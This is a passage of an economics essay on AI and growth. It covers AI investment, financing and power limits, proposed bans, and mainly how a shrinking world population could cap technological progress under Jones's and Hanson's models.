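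Automating tasks wouldn't remove every bottleneck. The blog Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and political systems take time to change. These limits make a sixfold or tenfold rise in the growth rate within a few years hard to believe, but they wouldn't keep growth at 2 percent, since today's economy is far from using all the energy and materials available. AI research has probably already sped up, and a large rise in economic growth within a decade or two is plausible, though the evidence doesn't yet make it likely.

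### Chips, electricity and borrowed money

Four American companies plan to spend up to $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. That is a little over half a percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. If this spending grew by 50 percent a year and world output by 5 percent (including inflation), it would reach a tenth of world output in about eight years and exceed it in about 15. Spending growth therefore has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

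Slower growth in spending would slow AI progress unless something else made up for it. If spending stayed constant, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, at about 49 percent a year instead of 2.5-fold. AI could compensate by speeding up research, so that developers got more from each chip. The METR assessment suggests that AI has begun to speed up research, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't run every experiment it wants.

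The present level of spending is easier to justify than its growth. Suppose investors want a 10 percent return on equipment that lasts five years. They must then earn about $177 billion a year on each $670 billion they invest. If they invest that much every year, they will have five years' worth of equipment in use at once, and must earn about $880 billion a year from it after running costs. That is about 0.7 percent of world output, which AI could earn without transforming the economy.

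Investors may lose patience before then. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that complicated financing could spread any losses, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. A company that borrows to build has to keep paying interest in bad years, so it is less able to survive them than one that builds from its own profits. A crash could halt construction even if the technology worked, just as American utilities cancelled reactors when demand weakened and interest rates rose.

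Electricity is mainly a local and short-term limit. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026), and the International Energy Agency expects this to reach 1,000 by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). That would be about 3 percent of the electricity the world now generates, so there is no shortage in principle. But planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than local grids can supply, and builders are also waiting for power equipment, memory and chip packaging.

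Shortages like these usually raise prices and attract new suppliers within a few years. The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is a more serious risk, because nobody could replace those factories quickly. Export controls mostly change who leads in AI. Since November 2026, an American rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

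### Proposed bans

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes how the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, several nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

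Neither has stopped anything yet. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the Democrats' victory in the November elections made strong AI laws much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign them.

A ban in one country would probably shift the most advanced work to other countries, as happened with nuclear power. A joint ban by the United States and China could last longer. It would be easier to enforce than most bans on research, because the largest AI models need chips that very few companies can make and huge data centres. Enforcement would get harder if researchers kept finding ways to train strong models with less computing power, since smaller projects are easier to hide.

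A ban on new models would leave existing ones available. Firms have barely begun to reorganise around the AI they already have, so wider use could still bring years of gains during a pause. Growth would suffer more later, when those gains ran out and no better models had arrived.

### Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

GDP alone can't identify the cause of a disappointment. Several other measures would help:

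| | AI can't do the work | AI works but growth barely changes | AI is stopped or starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on long, untidy tasks | Levels off below a reliable rate | Keeps rising | Rises until developers lose access to inputs |
| Market for AI chips | Chips stand idle and rents fall | Chips stay busy | Rents rise, or the law limits their use |
| Productivity outside the AI industry | Hardly changes, even at firms that use AI heavily | Rises for automated tasks, while other tasks hold back the total | Rises where firms can still get AI |

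The share of income that goes to AI would help distinguish modest growth from an explosion. If AI becomes much cheaper and its share falls, as happened with computers, weak links are still holding back output. If its share rises as it gets cheaper, firms are using it to replace more and more of what was scarce.

Trammell proposes a more direct test, in which increasinglarge groups of AI agents get the same research problem and a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Tadepalli would focus on measuring efficiency in the newest models, where existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. METR could also repeat its assessment of Anthropic. A speed-up that stayed near 2 would look like a single jump, while one that reached 4 and then 8 without faster growth in computing power would be strong evidence for the explosive case.

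The fast simulation by Jones and Tonetti is easy to test because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020 and exceeds 6 percent by 2030. The American economy is well behind that path, though automation could still speed up from a later start. Their slow simulation is almost impossible to test soon, because it adds only half a percentage point to growth over half a century, less than growth has often varied from one decade to the next. For 75 years, it also looks the same whether or not machines will eventually be able to do everything.

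## Falling population and where growth could stop without AI

If AI never does much of the world's research, people will have to keep doing it, and within a few decades there could be fewer of them every year. A shrinking population is the most concrete reason to expect a ceiling on technology, because the model behind it is simple enough to calculate how high the ceiling would be.

### When the population will start to shrink

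A population replaces itself if women have slightly more than two children on average. World fertility fell from 2.6 births per woman in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility is now too low to replace the population. Their study, *Terra Incognita*, puts the replacement rate for the world at about 2.2. The more familiar figure of 2.1 applies to countries where few children die.

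Researchers found a long decline in fertility in 219 of 236 countries, with no sign of an end in any of them. Very low fertility has also spread well beyond rich countries. In 2025 it was 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.52 in Brazil.

A population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations already born have not yet had all their children. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, counts 121 countries and territories with fertility at or below replacement, which together hold more than 70 percent of the world's people. It expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than today.

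The United Nations last published full population projections in 2024. In its main forecast, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, it peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

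Recent figures suggest that the UN's main population forecast is too high. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* notes that Turkey recorded 895,374 births in 2025, while the UN projects more than a million for 2026. In *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the UN put the probability that the world's population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent ten years earlier.

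The countries that do most of the research will shrink first. Kenny (2023) notes in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* that China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany accounted for 93 percent of the patent applications that inventors filed in their own countries in 2020. Those five will have 184 million fewer people aged 20 to 64 in 2050 than in 2020. In all high-income and upper-middle-income countries together, that age group peaks in 2027 and then shrinks by about 0.4 percent a year until 2050.

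### Why a shrinking population leads to a ceiling

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) applies the semi-endogenous model, in which ideas get harder to find, to a falling population. This simplified version assumes that everyone produces ideas while working, so research effort is proportional to population.

Suppose that technology now grows by 2 percent a year, that the difficulty parameter β is 3, and that twice as many people have ideas twice as fast. If today's technology A and today's population N both equal 1, then:

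growth rate of A = 0.02 × N / A³

The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. A³ grows three times as fast as A, at a rate of 0.06 × N / A³. Multiplying this rate by A³ gives the yearly increase in A³, which is 0.06 × N. A year of research by today's population therefore adds 0.06 to A³, however advanced technology already is.
2. If the population stays constant, A³ equals 1 + 0.06t after t years, which has no limit.
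3. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, the additions shrink too, from 0.06 to 0.0594 and so on. Even if they continue for ever, they add up to only 0.06 / 0.01, or 6. A³ therefore approaches 7, and A approaches the cube root of 7, which is about 1.91.

In other words, the shrinking population does only as much research in its whole future as a constant one does in a hundred years.

| Years from now | Technology, constant population | Yearly growth | Technology, shrinking population | Yearly growth | Population left |
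|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 percent | 1.00 | 2 percent | 100 percent |
| 50 | 1.59 | 0.50 percent | 1.50 | 0.36 percent | 61 percent |
| 100 | 1.91 | 0.29 percent | 1.69 | 0.15 percent | 37 percent |
| 200 | 2.35 | 0.15 percent | 1.84 | 0.04 percent | 14 percent |
| 500 | 3.14 | 0.06 percent | 1.91 | 0.002 percent | 0.7 percent |

Most of the slowdown in the first century happens even if the population stays constant. In that case, technology doubles after 117 years, again after about 1,050 and a third time after about 8,500.

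In this example, output per person rises in proportion to technology, so people end up 91 percent richer than today and stay that way. But total output shrinks, and after a century it is about 38 percent lower. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

### How the ceiling depends on the assumptions

With an initial growth rate g and a yearly population decline η, the general formula is:

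ceiling = (1 + β × g / (λ × η))^(1/β)

As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The table holds λ at 1 and initial growth at 2 percent, and gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's level of technology.

| Difficulty of finding ideas | Population falls 0.5 percent a year | 1 percent | 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| β = 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| β = 0 | 55 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

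A permanently shrinking population puts a ceiling on technology even if ideas never get harder to find, but the ceiling can be far higher if they get harder to find slowly or not at all. A β between 0 and 1 fits the patent evidence from Fort and colleagues better than a β of 3. With β in that range and the population falling by 1 percent a year, technology would eventually reach three to seven times its present level, and would still be growing by 0.3 to 0.7 percent a year after a century. Jones's example starts from growth of only 1 percent and ends with people 60 to 90 percent richer.

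A population decline of 1 percent a year is faster than anything the UN projects for this century. Its low-fertility scenario implies a fall of only about 0.5 percent a year after 2053. But the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde's calculation that fertility of 1.56 would eventually shrink a population by 0.9 percent a year, and fertility of 0.75 by 3.35 percent. Brazil's fertility is already below 1.56. If fertility fell to 0.75 worldwide, the ceiling with a β of 3 would be only 1.4 times today's level of technology.

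Jones also finds that waiting too long to raise birth rates could make the stagnation permanent. Parents don't consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies. But as the population falls and knowledge accumulates, the ideas of one more child add less and less to what people already know. In Jones's example, a society that changes course while productivity is growing by 1 percent or even 0.25 percent a year returns to lasting growth. Once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent, even the best policy leads to an empty planet, because the benefit of extra children no longer justifies the effort of raising them. The threshold depends on how much people in the model value having descendants, so the example shows that delay is risky but doesn't set a precise deadline.

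The basic model also assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if society lost a fixed share of its knowledge each year, living standards would eventually fall instead of levelling off. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, it would fall from today's 8.2 billion to about 55 million in 500 years. Many specialised skills might then have too few learners to survive, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania.

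### Hanson's forecast of an innovation pause

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reaches a similar conclusion without a difficulty parameter. He argues that innovation has kept pace with the size of the economy because two forces have roughly balanced each other. People use up the easiest innovations first, but a richer world has more resources and knowledge for finding new ones. If the economy shrinks to a tenth of its peak, it should produce at most a tenth as many innovations a year.

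He adds that a shrinking economy loses the advantages of large scale. A growing company will pay for an expensive factory to make each product more cheaply, but a company with fewer customers every year would spend less up front and accept a higher cost per product. It would also keep patching old, complicated systems instead of replacing them.

Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* turns this into a forecast. Hanson supposes that the world economy keeps doubling every D years until it suddenly begins to halve every H years. Total innovation depends on total output, and all the future output of the shrinking economy adds up to a finite amount. An economy that had kept growing would produce the same amount in T years, where:

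T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

World output has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. Hanson assumes that output will start to fall in 30 years, at the same rate as the population, and that a generation lasts 30 years. The last column includes the 30 years of normal growth before the fall.

| World fertility | Halving time | Innovation still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |
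| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |

The world would therefore get roughly as much further innovation as 60 to 90 years at the familiar rate would produce, though the last of it would take much longer to arrive. Innovation would then almost stop until well after fertility recovered, which Hanson thinks could plausibly take many centuries. He expects cheap human-level AI to prevent the pause if it arrives before the decline has gone too far.

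At 2 percent a year, 73 years of innovation would raise output per person about fourfold, including a factor of 2.4 after the decline began. Jones's formula gives a factor of 1.8 for the same halving time and a β of 3, so the two forecasts are fairly close despite their different assumptions.

One reader objected that fewer people would innovate more slowly but would not stop. That is true in any given year, but Hanson's point is that each year's innovations become a vanishing fraction of what people already know. Another reader thought that better institutions could produce more innovation from a population a tenth as large. This objection is better because Hanson assumes that innovation will keep following the size of the economy. His main reason is that governments and firms have had little success in raising it by other means.

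### Countries with low birth rates have grown faster

The record since 1950 looks much less gloomy. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether countries with fewer births grew more slowly once those babies reached working age. It compares birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with growth between 1970 and 2020, adjusting for each country's initial income and its numbers of younger and older workers.

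Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26 percent higher output per working-age adult by 2020. Their total output was about the same, although they had fewer workers. Similarly, across 722 local labour markets in the United States, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16 percent higher wages by 2020.

Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage of young workers encourages firms to adopt machines that do those workers' jobs. A birth rate one point lower was followed fifty years later by a working-age population about 16 percent smaller. They calculate that this alone should have cut output by nearly 10 percent, but total factor productivity was about 15 percent higher, which made up the loss. Countries with fewer births also exported more high-technology goods, and a larger share of their patents was for computing and other labour-saving technology.

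Deaths in the Second World War provided a further test, because military deaths were mostly of young men while civilian deaths reduced all age groups. In 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 percent of the pre-war population were associated with about 9 percent higher output per person in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with about 4 percent lower output, though this could be chance. If the pattern is real, growth benefited from a scarcity of young workers rather than from a smaller population as such.

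Smith doubts that low birth rates caused the faster growth. When Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, urbanisation and region together, the effect across countries shrinks from 23 log points (a log point is roughly a percent) to 4, with a standard error of 12, so it could easily be zero. Differences they didn't measure, such as the quality of institutions, might account for the rest. The estimate for total output is also so imprecise that a birth rate one point lower could have raised or reduced output by a quarter.

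The American result holds up better after these adjustments, at 7 log points. But Smith suspects that talented Americans moved, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of workers, to cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which already had low birth rates.

### Why country comparisons miss the supply of ideas

Even if Acemoglu and colleagues are right about cause and effect, their comparison can't test Jones's result, because ideas cross borders. A country with few young workers can buy robots designed elsewhere.

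Suppose that falling births around the world cut the growth of ideas from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, and that a shortage of workers adds half a percentage point to growth in the country with the fewest births. That country grows by 1.5 percent a year and the others by 1 percent. Comparing them would link low birth rates to faster growth, even though every country is growing more slowly than before. The comparison would not reveal the harm from a shortage of ideas, because the shortage would affect all countries alike.

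The patent results are similarly limited. They measure the share of a country's patents in labour-saving categories, so they are evidence about what kinds of things people invent, not how many. Acemoglu and colleagues say their findings are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth, but that claim is too strong for a model about the world's shared stock of ideas.

They are more cautious about the future, and warn that the coming declines, especially in China, will be faster than any in their data. Their mechanism also requires machines that can do the missing workers' jobs. If AI disappoints, such machines may not exist for much of the remaining work, and a shortage of workers would then mainly leave that work undone.

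The study gives good reason to doubt that ageing countries will fall behind their neighbours, but it offers little evidence on whether the technological frontier will keep advancing.

### Better education instead of more people

Education could make up for a falling population for some time. Kenny reports that the number of working-age people with education beyond secondary school rose from 28 million in 1950 to 840 million in 2020. It could rise by another 58 percent by 2040, or 2.3 percent a year, much faster than the population will grow. This group is more relevant to research than the whole population, since 94 percent of American inventors with international patents have a college degree.

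In Kenny's model, education first replaces population as the main source of progress and then runs into diminishing returns. Technology keeps improving as long as there are people, but much more slowly. Worldwide college enrolment rose from 10 to 40 percent over the past half-century. If it reached 100 percent and each extra graduate were as likely as today's to become a researcher, the gain would offset about 90 years of population decline at 1 percent a year, but enrolment could not rise any further to offset later decline.

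Could the quality of education keep rising instead? Jones considers a model in which a person's skill h grows with the time ℓ spent learning and fades at a rate d:

yearly change in h = a × ℓ × h^ψ − d × h

Here a measures how effective learning is, and ψ measures how much existing skill helps people learn more. Skill levels off if ψ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1, so a fixed amount of schooling can produce steady growth forever only if ψ is exactly 1.

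Jones finds that special case hard to believe, because every child starts with no schooling. Sixteen years of school would have to raise each generation's skills by a larger percentage than the last generation's, and studies of individual earnings haven't found this. It seems more likely that good schooling brings each generation to the same high level.

### A larger share of people doing research

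A society with fewer people could put a larger share of them into research. In the earlier example, with a β of 3, having ten times as many researchers in the same population would raise the ceiling from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's technology. A tool that permanently doubled each researcher's productivity would instead raise it to 2.4 times. So even AI that stopped improving after that doubling would raise the ceiling, though it would not remove it.

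A steadily rising share of people doing research would do more. If one person in a thousand does research today and the practical maximum is one in twenty, the share could rise 50-fold. The table shows how many years this rise could sustain various rates of technological growth, once growth had slowed to that rate, while the population fell by 1 percent a year.

| Growth of technology | β = 3 | β = 1 |
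|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 56 years | 130 years |
| 1 percent a year | 98 years | 196 years |
| 0.5 percent a year | 156 years | 261 years |

This assumes that the new researchers are as good as the present ones. If rich countries recruited more of their own people, the average quality of researchers would probably fall. But talented people in poorer countries have had little chance to do research. The five countries with 93 percent of patent applications have about a quarter of the world's people. If everyone else filed patents at the same rate, the total would almost quadruple, which would offset about 130 years of population decline. Patents are a rough guide to invention, but the unused potential is clearly large.

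Kenny's main recommendation is therefore to give people everywhere a fairer chance to innovate. This requires decades of better schools, laboratories and jobs, and probably more migration, but no new technology.

Researchers can also move to fields where progress is easier. Kenny points out that farmers solved their fertiliser shortage by switching to artificial fertiliser rather than by improving the mining of bird droppings. Batteries, optical fibre, LED lighting and genome sequencing have all improved exponentially, and the cost of space launches has fallen about 200-fold. These gains are consistent with a high β, which is already an average over many fields, but they show that progress doesn't depend on AI alone.

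### More births and longer lives

Governments have had little success in raising birth rates. Singapore offered about $1,500 for a second child and twice that for a third, yet its fertility rate was only 1.14 when Kenny wrote. The Czech Republic doubled its birth allowance in 2007 and had the same birth rate four years later. Cheaper childcare has raised fertility somewhat in Norway, Italy and Spain, but all three remain far below replacement.

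Fertility could also recover without any policy if groups with large families kept growing while others shrank. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. If 1 percent of the world's people belonged to groups growing by 2 percent a year, and the rest of the population shrank by 1 percent a year, the world's population would fall to about 40 percent of its present size after 130 years. It would be back to its present size about 225 years from the start.

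That depends on the children of large families having large families themselves, and the decline in 219 countries gives reason to doubt that they will. They would also need to become researchers at least as often as other people. But the population can keep falling forever only if no such group anywhere keeps its birth rate high for a few centuries.

Medicine could also offset falling births by lengthening lives. If average lifespans doubled, the population would eventually be twice as large for the same number of births, which offsets 70 years of decline. If nobody died, the population could not shrink. Sözcü quotes a UN projection of about 132.5 million births in 2026. If births then fell by 1 percent a year forever, they would still add about 13 billion people in total. Progress would eventually slow to the pace expected with a constant population, but it would have no ceiling.

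Human enhancement would have to make each generation of researchers about 35 percent more productive than the last to cancel a decline of 1 percent a year. Inherited changes could in principle accumulate from one generation to the next, unlike schooling. This is speculative, since nobody has shown that enhancement can make people more inventive.

Hanson adds that people hoping for life extension or artificial wombs would have to develop them, make them cheap and get them past regulators before innovation faded. In Jones's example, 63 percent of all future research takes place in the first hundred years.

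### Whether a future without advanced AI must stagnate

Growth at the frontier would probably slow if AI added little. American growth has come mostly from sources that must run out, the number of potential researchers will eventually begin to fall, and none of the likely substitutes can keep rising forever.

Whether growth would level off within a century or two is much less certain. If β is 3, the pessimists are right even if the number of researchers stays constant. If β is closer to 1 and poorer countries supply many more researchers, growth of 1 percent a year could last about two centuries. Economists don't yet know which value is more accurate.

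Poorer countries would still have a long way to catch up. *Terra Incognita* puts Mexico's output per person at about 28 percent of the American level and Tunisia's at 18 percent. Growing at 2 percent a year, Mexico would need 64 years to reach the American level and Tunisia would need 87. World output per person could therefore rise for most of a century without new technology.

The weakest claim is that stagnation would last for ever. Jones's ceiling exists only if the population never stops shrinking, and Jones says the result is not a forecast. In the model, all ideas are interchangeable additions to one stock, but a single discovery could change how research works or how long people live. Even the shrinking population in the example would still do as much research as a hundred years at today's rate. For the ceiling to hold, none of that research could produce a way to extend life, raise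 fertility, improve researchers or build the AI that had disappointed earlier.

A few centuries of slow growth are therefore a realistic danger without advanced AI, especially if β is high and fertility settles near 1.5 or below. For growth to stop permanently, much more would have to go wrong and remain unfixed for as long as people exist.
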